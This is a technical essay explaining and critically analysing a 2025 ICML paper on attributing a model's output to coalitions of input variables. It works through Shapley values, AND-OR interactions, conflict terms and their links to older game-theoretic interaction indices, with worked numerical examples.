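# Zhang Quanshi's work on attributing a model's output to groups of inputs

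## Why grouping inputs changes their Shapley values

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score. If a model classifies a film review as negative, a word's score measures how far it pushed the model toward that classification. Researchers in explainable AI use these scores to check what a model relied on, and many compute them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) addresses a problem with this practice. A group of inputs often has a different score from the sum of its members' scores, so the explanation depends on how the input is divided beforehand. The paper traces the mismatch to particular interactions between inputs and proposes a new measure of a group's importance.

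### Masking and the Shapley value

Suppose an input consists of n variables, numbered 1 to n, which together form the set N. A variable can be a word in a sentence, a region of an image, or a stone on a Go board. Measuring a variable's contribution requires the model's output without it, but most models cannot accept an input with a missing variable. The usual solution is masking, which means replacing the variable with a neutral value, or removing it where the input allows. For a language model, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) describes replacing a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model) with a fixed baseline embedding. In Go, one can take the stone off the board. The attributions depend on the choice of neutral value, because different values lead to different outputs.

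The value v(L) is the model's output when only the variables in the set L remain and the others are masked. This output has to be a single number. For a classifier, it is often the log odds of the class in question, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that class.

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in the early 1950s. Imagine starting from a fully masked input and restoring the variables one at a time, in some order. Each variable changes the output by some amount when it arrives. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of the change that variable i makes, over all n! possible orders:

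φ(i) = Σ over L ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |L|! (n − |L| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the variables in L come before i. There are |L|! ways to arrange the variables before i and (n − |L| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The second bracket is the change from adding i when the variables in L are already present.

The attraction of the rule is that no other satisfies these four axioms together:

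- **Efficiency:** the values of all the variables add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output on the full input and the output on the fully masked one.
- **Symmetry:** two variables that always make the same difference receive the same value.
- **Additivity:** if the output is a sum of two functions, a variable's value is the sum of its values for each.
- **Dummy:** a variable that never changes the output receives zero.

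All four concern a fixed list of players, so none constrains how the values under one division of the input relate to those under another.

### One pair, two answers

Suppose a model's output is the product of three inputs, x1·x2·x3, where each input is 1 when present and 0 when masked. If the inputs are unmasked one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 only when the last one is unmasked, so the whole change is attributed to that input. Each input comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2 add up to 2/3.

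If inputs 1 and 2 are merged into one player, they are always present or masked together. The two players, the pair and input 3, can be ordered in two ways. The pair comes last in one of these orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) calls this quantity the Merge Shapley value. Although the model and the input are unchanged, the pair's value is 1/6 lower than the sum of its members' separate values, and input 3's value is 1/6 higher, because the pair occupies one place in the order where its members occupied two.

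Splitting an input has the reverse effect. If input 3 is split into two pieces and the model needs both, each of the four players gets 1/4. The combined share of inputs 1 and 2 drops from 2/3 to 1/2, although those inputs haven't changed. In some models, grouping doesn't change the total. With the output x1·x2 + x3, inputs 1 and 2 get 1/2 each, and the merged pair gets 1.

Real applications seldom have one correct way to divide the input. Language models read tokens, which may be words or fragments of words, and the fragments vary from model to model. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s" while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so they used words as their input variables. But a word is not always the natural unit either, since an idiom has a meaning that its words lack.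 With images, an analyst can attribute to single pixels, square patches or the outlines of objects. With Go positions, the units can be single stones or the shapes of several stones that players think in.

In tabular data, the way an input is represented can greatly change its Shapley value. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) left a classifier fixed and sorted people's ages into twelve ranges of equal width before running SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. For one person in a US income dataset, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank among the features fell from first to fifth. A lender accused of age discrimination could choose the explanation based on age ranges to make age seem less important.

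A later test suggests that such large drops in rank are not typical. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's predictions for 120 people, first with age in exact years and then in ranges. To measure how much the attributions vary between runs, Patel reran the explainer on unchanged data. The shift in age's attribution exceeded this noise in all six conditions, by a median factor of between 2.4 and 59. However, the ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. Patel also notes that rounding an age to its range changes the model's input, which may account for part of the shift.

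Both studies coarsen the values of one variable, which is related to merging several variables. Merging is cleaner in one respect, because joining two words into a phrase doesn't change the sentence given to the model. Any change in the attributions therefore comes only from how the analyst divided the sentence.

Zheng and colleagues turn the mismatch into a definition, their Definition 3.1. A coalition S is a set of input variables treated as one unit. There is a conflict of attributions for S when

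attribution of S ≠ Σ over i ∈ S of φ(i),

that is, when the importance of the coalition as a unit differs from the sum of its members' own importances. In the product example, with the merged player's Shapley value on the left, the two sides are 1/2 and 2/3.

If a coalition's attribution were defined as the sum of its members' Shapley values, the two would never conflict, and we would learn nothing about the model by comparing them. A useful measure therefore needs a separate definition, and Zheng and colleagues build theirs from the joint effects of inputs.

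### AND and OR interactions

In one of the paper's examples, "It was raining cats and dogs outside", the words "raining cats and dogs" together mean heavy rain. Masking "cats" removes that meaning, even though the other three words remain. An effect that appears only when every variable in a set is present is called an AND interaction. Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who worked it out in 1959 for bargaining among many players.

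Other effects, called OR interactions, appear when at least one variable in a set is present. In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to signal a negative opinion, and the second adds little to the first.

To measure both kinds, the method divides the model's output into two parts, v(L) = v_and(L) + v_or(L), with the division chosen so that as few interactions as possible have sizeable effects. For a set of variables T, the two interactions are then

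I_and(T) = Σ over L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v_and(L)

I_or(T) = − Σ over L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) · v_or(N∖L)

The alternating signs subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside T. For two variables, the first formula gives v_and({1,2}) − v_and({1}) − v_and({2}) + v_and(∅), which is the effect of the pair beyond the effects of each variable alone. If the product x1·x2·x3 is treated wholly as an AND part, its only nonzero interaction is among all three inputs, with an effect of 1.

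The OR formula is the AND formula with presence and absence exchanged, so it masks the variables in L instead of keeping them. Suppose the two adjectives are the only variables, and the output is 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. The OR formula gives −(1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = 1 for the pair and 0 for each word alone, so one interaction describes the model completely. With only AND interactions, the model needs three: +1 for "boring", +1 for "disappointing", and −1 for the pair to cancel the double counting. The method uses both kinds because an explanation with fewer terms is easier to read. In this case, it is also closer to what a person would say about the sentence.

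Together the interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the input, whichever variables one keeps:

v(L) = v(∅) + Σ over nonempty T ⊆ L of I_and(T) + Σ over T with T ∩ L ≠ ∅ of I_or(T)

The equation adds the AND interactions whose variables are all present and the OR interactions with at least one variable present. For ten input variables, it holds on all 1,024 masked inputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* that the alternating signs are the only coefficients for which the equation holds on every masked input.

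The reproduction property is an algebraic identity, so it is not evidence that interactions reveal a network's reasoning, though it is sometimes cited as such. It would hold exactly even if v were a table of random numbers, since AND interactions alone supply as many adjustable quantities as there are masked inputs. Whether a few interactions suffice is an empirical question, and there is evidence that they do. Qin and colleagues gave large language models multiple-choice questions and closely approximated the outputs on all the masked inputs with the strongest 3 or 5 percent of the interactions.

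In the same experiments, Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt around a question, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In the examples they examined where the model's output stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed greatly in size. They interpret this as hidden instability in the models. It could equally be a reason for caution about treating interactions as a model's stable inner logic, and comparing interactions before and after a prompt change cannot show which interpretation is right.

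### The research programme and the versions of the paper

Zhang Quanshi is an associate professor at the John Hopcroft Center of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he leads an explainable AI group. Huiqi Deng, who has a doctorate in applied mathematics, was a postdoctoral fellow under him. Much of the group's work since 2020 is based on the idea that a network's behaviour on a given input can be reduced to a modest number of interactions that one can compute and list.

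In an early paper, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020) divided inputs into coalitions whose members mainly reinforce or mainly weaken one another. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used Harsanyi interactions to design a network that computes accurate Shapley values in a single forward pass, whereas the usual calculation needs a great many masked inputs. The group then turned to training, and Ren and colleagues derived a two-phase account of how networks learn interactions. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) aim to replace explanation methods designed by trial and error with one derived from first principles, though they say it is an open problem whether such an explanation exists.

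The coalition paper is a smaller part of this programme that connects the group's interactions to the attributions most practitioners already use. The first version, which Zheng, Deng and Zhang posted in September 2023, contained only the theory. A second version in November 2023 added Bo Fan as an author. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 lists only the original three authors. It includes three metrics for how faithfully a coalition reflects the model's own grouping of inputs, along with experiments on artificial functions, text, images and Go. The authors updated the preprint again in February 2026.

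## The coalition attribution and the proof of where the conflict comes from

A model's interactions add up to its output and determine its Shapley values. Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as a rule for dividing up interactions, then define a coalition's attribution by a similar rule. The conflict between a coalition's attribution and those of its members comes from the interactions that the two rules treat differently.

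### Dividing an interaction among its members

By their Theorem 3.2, a variable's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in all the interactions it belongs to:

φ(i) = Σ over T ∋ i of (1/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

The published proof manipulates binomial coefficients, but a shorter argument works too. Suppose we restore the masked variables one at a time in a random order. An AND interaction takes effect when the last of its |T| members is restored, and an OR interaction takes effect when the first is restored. Each member has a 1/|T| chance of being last and the same chance of being first, so its average share of the effect is 1/|T| in both cases.

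Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, credit the AND half of this result to Harsanyi's 1963 work. The OR half follows because OR interactions mirror AND interactions, as Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*.

In "It was raining cats and dogs outside", the word "cats" receives a quarter of the effect of the four-word idiom. If the model also has an AND interaction between "raining" and "cats", then "cats" receives half of that effect too. Every other interaction that includes "cats" is split equally among its words in the same way.

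Theorem 3.3 does the same for the Banzhaf value, which goes back to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose on majority voting. The Banzhaf value averages the change that variable i makes over all 2^(n−1) sets of other variables, with equal weight on each set. This amounts to tossing a coin for every other variable to decide whether it is present. Variable i completes an AND interaction only if all |T| − 1 other members are present, and it starts an OR interaction only if they are all absent. Both events have probability 1/2^(|T|−1), so

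B(i) = Σ over T ∋ i of (1/2^(|T|−1)) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

In an interaction of two variables, each gets half of the effect, as with the Shapley value. With three variables, each gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is not assigned to any variable. With four, half of the effect is unassigned. The Shapley value always distributes the whole effect, and Zheng and colleagues extend that rule to coalitions.

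### From single variables to a coalition

Their equation 6 defines the attribution of a coalition S as

A(S) = Σ over T ⊇ S of (|S|/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

The sum runs over the interactions that contain every member of S, and the coalition receives one share of each interaction's effect per member. Suppose a model splits "raining" into "rain" and "-ing" and has an AND interaction among "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs". The coalition of "rain" and "-ing" then receives two fifths of the interaction's effect. An interaction that contains "rain" but not "-ing" adds nothing to the coalition's attribution.

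Zheng and colleagues present the formula as a natural extension of Theorem 3.2 but do not prove that it is the only reasonable one. Their axioms, listed below, would also hold if the weight |S|/|T| were replaced by another function of the two sizes. One further requirement, which seems right, determines the weight. If every interaction contains either all of S or none of it, the coalition should receive exactly the total that its members receive separately. In a model with a single interaction T that contains S, the members' Shapley values add up to |S|/|T| of the interaction's effect, so the coalition's weight must also be |S|/|T|.

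The product x1·x2·x3 has only one interaction, which contains all three inputs. Under this requirement, A({1,2}) is therefore 2/3, the same as the sum of the two inputs' Shapley values, so there is no conflict by this measure. Merging the two inputs and recomputing gives the pair a Shapley value of 1/2, so the coalition attribution is a different quantity from the Shapley value of merged inputs.

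### Where the conflict comes from

Every interaction T stands in one of three relations to a coalition S: it contains all of S, some of S, or none of S. In each case, the members of S together receive |T ∩ S|/|T| of its effect through their Shapley values. If T contains all of S, this fraction is |S|/|T|, which is the coalition's own share. If T contains none of S, the fraction is zero. Only the partial interactions, which contain some members of S but not all, remain. This gives Theorem 3.4:

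Σ over i ∈ S of φ(i) = A(S) + C(S)

C(S) = Σ over T with ∅ ≠ T ∩ S ≠ S of (|T ∩ S|/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

The conflict term C(S) is the members' combined share of all the partial interactions. Zhou and colleagues, who apply the measure to Go, print the relation with the sign reversed, as if A(S) exceeded the members' sum by C(S).

A numerical example, adapted from a diagram in the coalition paper, shows how interaction effects are counted. A model with four inputs has three AND interactions, with effects of 12 on {1,2,3,4}, 6 on {1,2} and 9 on {2,3,4}. The coalition is S = {1,2}.

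| Interaction | Effect | φ(1) | φ(2) | φ(3) | φ(4) | A(S) | C(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 6 and 9, which add up to 15, but their coalition's attribution is 12. The difference of 3 is input 2's share of the interaction on {2,3,4}, which includes input 2 but not input 1.

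Theorem 3.6 makes the same separation for a single member:

φ(i) = A(S)/|S| + Σ over T ∋ i with T ⊉ S of (1/|T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

Inputs 1 and 2 each get 6, half of the coalition's 12. This is all of input 1's Shapley value, but input 2's also includes 3 from its partial interaction. When S has only one member, no interaction can contain only part of it, so A({i}) = φ(i) (Corollary 3.7).

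Corollary 3.5 shows that if a coalition has no partial interactions, the conflict is zero and each member's Shapley value is an equal share of A(S). Inputs 3 and 4 are such a coalition, because every interaction in the table contains both or neither. Their attribution as a pair is 6 + 6 = 12, and their Shapley values are 6 each.

The converse is false because partial interactions can cancel. If input 1 also had an effect of −3 on its own, its Shapley value would drop to 3 and the sum of the members' values would drop to 12. The conflict term for {1,2} would be zero even though the model used each input separately. A zero conflict is weak evidence that a model treats a group as a unit.

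Partial interactions also include those inside the coalition. For {1,2,3}, the interaction between inputs 1 and 2 is partial because it lacks input 3, so its effect of 6 goes into the conflict term. Only the interaction among all four inputs counts toward the attribution, which is three quarters of that interaction's effect of 12, or 9. Adding input 3 to the coalition {1,2} lowers its attribution from 12 to 9, although every interaction in the model is positive. Similarly, if "boring" and "film" each influence a classification separately, those effects count toward the conflict, not toward the attribution of "boring film".

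A(S) is therefore best understood as a measure of how strongly a model uses S as a whole, alone or with other inputs. It is a poor measure of the total influence of the inputs in S. The conflict, which Zheng and colleagues describe as naturally unavoidable, follows from their definition of A(S). The definition leaves out interactions that include only some of the inputs in S, so Theorem 3.4 is an identity in which those interactions make up the difference. The theorem is useful because it identifies the specific interactions behind the discrepancy, which an analyst can then inspect.

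### What carries over from the Shapley value

Zheng and colleagues claim five axioms for the coalition attribution:

- **Anonymity:** renumbering the variables does not change a coalition's attribution.
- **Symmetry for variables:** if variables i and j always make the same difference to the output, adding either one to a set that contains neither gives coalitions with equal attributions.
- **Symmetry for coalitions:** if two coalitions of the same size are interchangeable, along with all their equal-sized subsets, adding either one to a set outside both gives equal attributions.
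- **Additivity:** if the output is a sum of two functions, a coalition's attribution is the sum of its attributions for each.
- **Dummy:** if any member of a coalition never changes the output, the coalition's attribution is zero.

The dummy axiom is much stronger than its counterpart for single variables. Suppose the four-input model has a fifth input that it ignores. This input has a Shapley value of zero, so adding it to {1,2} leaves the members' sum at 15. But the coalition's attribution falls from 12 to 0, because no interaction contains all of {1,2,5}, and the whole 15 becomes conflict. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the coalition without the irrelevant variable may still have a nonzero attribution. The attribution therefore depends heavily on which inputs an analyst includes in the coalition. A phrase could lose its entire attribution if the analyst included a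 comma that the model ignores.

Efficiency does not carry over in its usual form, because coalition attributions leave a remainder. Corollary 3.8 adds it back:

v(N) − v(∅) = A(S) + Σ over i ∉ S of φ(i) + C(S)

In the example, 27 = 12 + 12 + 3. Dividing the four inputs into {1,2} and {3,4} gives attributions of 12 and 12, which leave 3 unassigned. If all four inputs form one coalition, only the interaction among all of them counts, and the coalition's attribution is 12 rather than 27. Zheng and colleagues call the corollary another type of efficiency, but the attributions under a given division add up to the output only when the conflict term is included.

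### Fitting the AND-OR split

For a real network, the interactions depend on how one divides the output into its AND and OR parts. Zheng and colleagues take their method from Li and Zhang, who write

v_and(L) = ½ v(L) + γ(L)

v_or(L) = ½ v(L) − γ(L)

with one adjustable number γ(L) for each masked input. Ten variables require 1,024 of these numbers. A computer then searches for the values that minimise

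Σ over T ⊆ N of ( |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)| )

The search looks for a split that makes this sum small. Penalising absolute sizes tends to push weak effects to exactly zero, as in the lasso, a statistical method. Li and Zhang start the search from an even split, with every γ(L) at zero. They also allow a small error in how the interactions reproduce each masked output, for example up to 5 percent of the gap between v(N) and v(∅).

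The tolerance exists partly because interactions amplify noise. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the masked outputs have independent noise of variance σ², the interaction of T has noise variance 2^|T|·σ². This affects large coalitions most, because A(S) uses only interactions with at least |S| members. For a coalition of five variables, every term in the sum has at least 32 times the noise variance of a single output.

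### The same model with different coalition attributions

Shapley values do not depend on the split, because they are computed directly from v. By additivity, the values for the two parts always add up to the values for the whole. A(S) can change with the split, as one can check with x1 OR x2, the function from the example of the two adjectives. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 1/2 each under every split.

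| Split | AND interactions | OR interactions | Cost | A({1,2}) | C({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All OR | none | 1 on the pair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | ½ on each input, −½ on the pair | ½ on the pair | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All AND | 1 on each input, −1 on the pair | none | 3 | −1 | 2 |

All three splits reproduce the model exactly on every masked input, but the pair's attribution can be positive, zero or negative depending on the split. Minimising the cost resolves the ambiguity here, because only the all-OR split has a cost of 1. Chen and colleagues give a longer example, x1∧x2∧x3 + x2∧x3 + x3∧x4 + x4∨x5, where ∧ means AND and ∨ means OR. One can describe it with three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or with six AND interactions. Applying equation 6 to inputs 4 and 5 gives an attribution of 1 under the shorter description and −1 under the longer one.

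For some functions, more than one split minimizes the sum of the effects' absolute values. The function x1 + x2 has a separate effect of 1 for each input, so this sum is 2. The function also equals (x1 AND x2) + (x1 OR x2), since both expressions are 0 with no inputs, 1 with one and 2 with both. This second split has the same sum and the same number of interactions, so counting interactions would not decide between the two. No split can have a smaller sum of absolute values, because the effects have to add up to v(N) − v(∅) = 2. The separate effects give A({1,2}) = 0, and the joint ones give 2. Mixtures of the two splits are also minimal and give every value in between.

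An additive function is the clearest case of two inputs working independently, so 0 is the natural answer. Li and Zhang start from the even split, which gives 0, but the criterion itself provides no reason to prefer 0 to 2.

Chen and colleagues fitted the split twice for BERT, a language model, on a sentence from a film-review dataset, using different starting values for γ. The 100 strongest interactions from the two fits overlapped by only 21 percent. They attribute this to separate local minima with similar losses, but the loss is convex in γ, so every local minimum is also a global one. The disagreement must come from ties, near-ties, or stopping the search before it converged.

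To address this, they fit several models trained for the same task together. For each set of variables, the main penalty applies only to the largest effect across the models, so an interaction that all of them share is penalized little more than one that appears in a single model. In tests with two sizes of BERT, this method found more common interactions than separate fits did. But agreement between models is a questionable standard for explaining one of them, since the interactions unique to that model may be what an analyst most needs to find. Zheng and colleagues use the single-model fit. The overlap figure concerns individual interactions. A sum such as A(S) could be more stable than its terms, but the example of x1 + x2 shows that it need not be.

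### Axioms that depend on the split

The proofs of the axioms assume that the AND and OR parts inherit the properties of the whole output. This is true for the dummy axiom if the minimisation is exact. If a model ignores input i, masking i in both parts of any split does not change their sum. It removes every AND interaction that contains i and cannot increase the OR interactions' contribution to the objective being minimised. The optimal split therefore has no AND interactions that contain i, so its AND part ignores i, and its OR part must ignore i as well.

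Symmetry is less certain to hold. The three inputs in x1 + x2 + x3 are interchangeable, but one of the minimal splits writes x1 + x3 as (x1 AND x3) + (x1 OR x3) and leaves x2 separate. Under that split, A({1,3}) is 2 and A({2,3}) is 0, although symmetry requires them to be equal.

Additivity can fail even when every cheapest split gives the same attribution. Take the three functions x1 OR x2, −x1 and −x2. The pair's attribution is 1 for x1 OR x2. It is 0 for each of the other two, because each ignores one of the inputs. The three attributions add up to 1. The sum of the functions, however, is

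(x1 OR x2) − x1 − x2 = −(x1 AND x2)

and its cheapest description is a single AND interaction of −1. The pair's attribution for the whole is therefore −1. Keeping the original splits of the three functions would preserve the total of 1, but at a cost of 3 instead of 1.

The appendix proof of additivity avoids this problem by assuming that the AND part of the whole equals the sum of its components' AND parts, and likewise for the OR parts. This holds if the analyst reuses the components' splits for the whole. It also holds under a fixed linear rule, such as splitting every function evenly or using only AND interactions. The AND-only rule turns A(S) into an index that game theorists defined in 1999. If the analyst instead refits the split for the whole, the combined split is still one of those with the smallest sum of absolute effects, provided all the components' effects have the same sign.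 This is because no split can bring that sum below the absolute difference between v(N) and v(∅).

Real networks usually have effects of both signs. If an ensemble averages the outputs of two networks, a phrase's Shapley values in the ensemble are always the averages of its values in the two networks, but its coalition attribution may not be.

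## Comparison with regrouped Shapley values and older group measures

Analysts who find that grouping changes an explanation have usually merged some inputs and recomputed the Shapley values. In the 2023 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues defined the conflict this way, as a difference between attributions computed under two divisions of the same input. Theorem 3.4 instead compares the members' Shapley values with A(S). A calculation from the definitions shows that partial interactions, which explain the difference in Theorem 3.4, do not explain the change caused by merging.

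### What merging does to an interaction

Let M(S) be the Shapley value of S when its members form a single player. Merging leaves the size of every interaction effect alone and changes only how many players share it. Suppose an AND interaction T includes at least one member of S. After the merger, one player stands in for all of T's members inside S, while the |T∖S| members outside S remain separate. The effect appears when these |T∖S| + 1 players are all present, so each receives an equal share. The same count applies to OR interactions. Therefore

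M(S) = Σ over T with T ∩ S ≠ ∅ of 1/(|T∖S| + 1) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

Before the merger, the members of S together received |T ∩ S|/|T| of the same effect. Subtracting gives the regrouping gap:

M(S) − Σ over i ∈ S of φ(i) = − Σ over T with T ∩ S ≠ ∅ of [ (|T ∩ S| − 1) · |T∖S| ] / [ |T| · (|T∖S| + 1) ] · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ]

The coefficient is zero when T includes only one member of S, because merging then doesn't change the number of sharers. It is also zero when T lies inside S, because S receives the entire effect either way. The gap therefore comes only from interactions with at least two members of S and at least one input outside S. These include interactions that contain all of S, which never enter the conflict term C(S).

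The earlier example of "raining", split into "rain" and "-ing", shows the difference. If the five-part idiom is the model's only interaction, the two fragments together receive two fifths of its effect, while the whole word, used as one input, receives a quarter. The word's score changes even though there are no partial interactions and C(S) is therefore zero, so an analyst could not explain the change by looking for partial interactions.

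In the four-input example from the previous section, the Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2 add up to 15. Merging the two inputs gives 4 from the interaction among all four inputs, 6 from the interaction on {1,2} and 3 from the one on {2,3,4}, so M({1,2}) = 13. The loss of 2 comes entirely from the four-input interaction. A({1,2}) = 12, which is 3 less than the sum of the Shapley values, and this loss comes entirely from the interaction on {2,3,4}.

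For a coalition of two, no partial interaction contributes to the regrouping gap, because a partial interaction includes only one member of the pair and an interaction that contributes to the gap includes both. In larger coalitions, an interaction can be partial and still contribute to the gap. For S = {1,2,3}, the interaction on {2,3,4} is an example, since it includes 2 and 3 but not 1.

The regrouping gap is the same for every AND-OR split, because M(S) and the Shapley values come directly from the model's masked outputs, whereas C(S) can change with the split. For x1 OR x2, C(S) was 0, 1 or 2 depending on the split, while the regrouping gap is always 0.

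Zheng and colleagues argue against forcing the two sides of the conflict to agree while ignoring the interactions behind the disagreement. They regard an attribution that explains the conflict as more faithful. That is a reasonable aim, but A(S) still has the original problem, because its value depends on which basic units the analyst chooses before computing it. If the analyst treats inputs 1 and 2 as one variable from the start, its attribution equals its Shapley value, 13, by Corollary 3.7. The attribution is 12 if the same inputs are a coalition of two variables. Merging inputs 3 and 4 also raises A({1,2}) from 12 to 14, because the four-input interaction then has three members instead of four.

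### The chaining interaction index

When a description uses only AND interactions, A(S) is the index that Marichal and Roubens introduced for players in a game or criteria in a decision in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games* (1999). Their formula (3) gives S a share |S|/|T| of the Harsanyi dividend of every set T that contains S. Zheng and colleagues cite another 1999 article on interaction indices, by Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens, but not this one.

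Marichal and Roubens started from orders of arrival, not from a rule for sharing effects. Players join one at a time until the last member of S arrives. If L is the set of outsiders present at that moment, the joint effect of S is

Σ over K ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|K|) · v(K ∪ L)

For a pair {i,j}, this equals v(L ∪ {i,j}) − v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L ∪ {j}) + v(L), which is how much more i contributes when j is present than when j is absent. The index averages this joint effect over all n! orders. The name comes from the chain of growing sets that each order produces, from the empty set to N.

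The formula depends on which interactions remain in the alternating sum. Any interaction that lacks a member of S cancels. An interaction T that contains S remains if all members of T outside S have arrived by the time S is complete. This happens when the last member of T to arrive belongs to S, which has probability |S|/|T|.

Marichal and Roubens read the result as the degree of interaction among the members of S, while Zheng and colleagues read it as the importance of S. For the function x1 + x2, the AND-only index of the pair is 0. This is sensible as a measure of interaction, since neither input affects what the other contributes, but odd as a measure of importance, because the pair produces the whole output.

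Adding an irrelevant input to a coalition raises the same issue. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, 2006) lists an axiom under which any group that contains a dummy player and at least one other player has an index of zero. This requirement is natural for an interaction index, because an input that the model ignores cannot take part in a joint effect. The dummy axiom of Zheng and colleagues applies the same requirement to a measure of importance, where it is much harder to justify.

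The 2025 paper changes the formula most in its treatment of redundancy. For x1 OR x2, the AND-only index is −1, which correctly indicates that the inputs overlap. As a measure of importance, however, −1 would suggest that the pair lowers the output, although it raises it from 0 to 1. With an OR interaction, the pair's attribution is 1. But x1 AND x2 also gives 1, so the sign of A(S) no longer distinguishes inputs that only work together from inputs that can replace each other.

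The OR part of A(S) is the chaining index of the dual game of v_or. The dual game's value for a set L is v_or(N) − v_or(N∖L), the drop in v_or when L is masked. The AND interactions of this dual game are the OR interactions of v_or. The 2025 paper applies the older chaining index to each part of the output and adds the results. It also contributes Theorem 3.4 and the three faithfulness metrics.

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues distinguish their measure, A(S), from interaction indices because these usually isolate the effect of one set, while A(S) summarises overlapping effects in a single score. This distinguishes A(S) from a Harsanyi interaction, but not from the chaining index or the index of Grabisch and Roubens, both of which also add up effects over all the sets that contain S.

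Game theorists have separate measures for a group's importance. *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values* (Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, 2007) studies values that measure a coalition's overall influence. The generalized Shapley value, which is the same as M(S), averages what a coalition adds when it joins as a block. *Union Shapley Value* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) proposes measuring a group's value by the effect of removing it from the game, and identifies a dual approach that measures synergy instead. In this literature, A(S) belongs with the measures of interaction.

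### The surplus of a merged coalition

Zhang's group had already compared a merged coalition with its members in 2020, in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. They measured interaction as the merged coalition's Shapley value minus the sum of its members' values, each computed with the other members absent. In the four-input example, the merged pair's Shapley value is 13. Input 1's value is 0 when input 2 is absent, and input 2's value is 3 when input 1 is absent, so the interaction is 13 − (0 + 3) = 10.

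To measure cooperation, each member's value must be computed with the coalition's other members absent. In the product x1·x2·x3, inputs 1 and 2 have no effect without each other, but the regrouping gap is −1/6, which looks like interference. When the other member is absent, each has a value of 0, so the surplus is the merged pair's full value of 1/2. The regrouping gap is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, even though it compares a coalition with its parts.

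For a pair, the 2020 measure equals the Shapley interaction index, which Guillermo Owen defined for pairs in 1972 and Grabisch later extended to larger sets. For larger coalitions, the 2020 measure also includes interactions among only some of the members, and these can cancel one another.

The table compares four measures. Here s is the size of S, t is the size of an interaction T, and k is the number of inputs in both S and T. The last column gives the result for the pair {1,2} in the four-input example.

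| Measure | Share if T contains all of S | Share if T contains part of S | Pair {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of members' Shapley values | s/t | k/t | 15 |
| Coalition attribution A(S) | s/t | 0 | 12 |
| Regrouped Shapley value M(S) | 1/(t − s + 1) | 1/(t − k + 1) | 13 |
| Shapley interaction index (AND only) | 1/(t − s + 1) | 0 | 10 |

As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the weight s/t counts every member of the coalition, while 1/(t − s + 1) counts the coalition as one representative. The choice matters most for large coalitions. A coalition of five inputs receives half of a ten-input interaction under the first weight and a sixth under the second. Merging the coalition into one player changes the weight but keeps every interaction that involves any of its members. Replacing the sum of the members' Shapley values with A(S) keeps the weight s/t but drops the interactions that include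 only some of the members. Theorem 3.4 describes only this second change.

Fujimoto and colleagues also show which axioms lead to each count. Two of these axioms concern partnerships, which are coalitions whose members contribute nothing unless all of them are present. This means that no AND interaction includes only some members of a partnership. The first axiom requires a partnership's index to equal the value of the single player obtained by merging it. Together with efficiency and their basic axioms, it leaves only the Shapley interaction index. The second requires the partnership's index to equal any member's value times a factor that depends only on the partnership's size. Replacing the first axiom with the second leaves only the chaining index.

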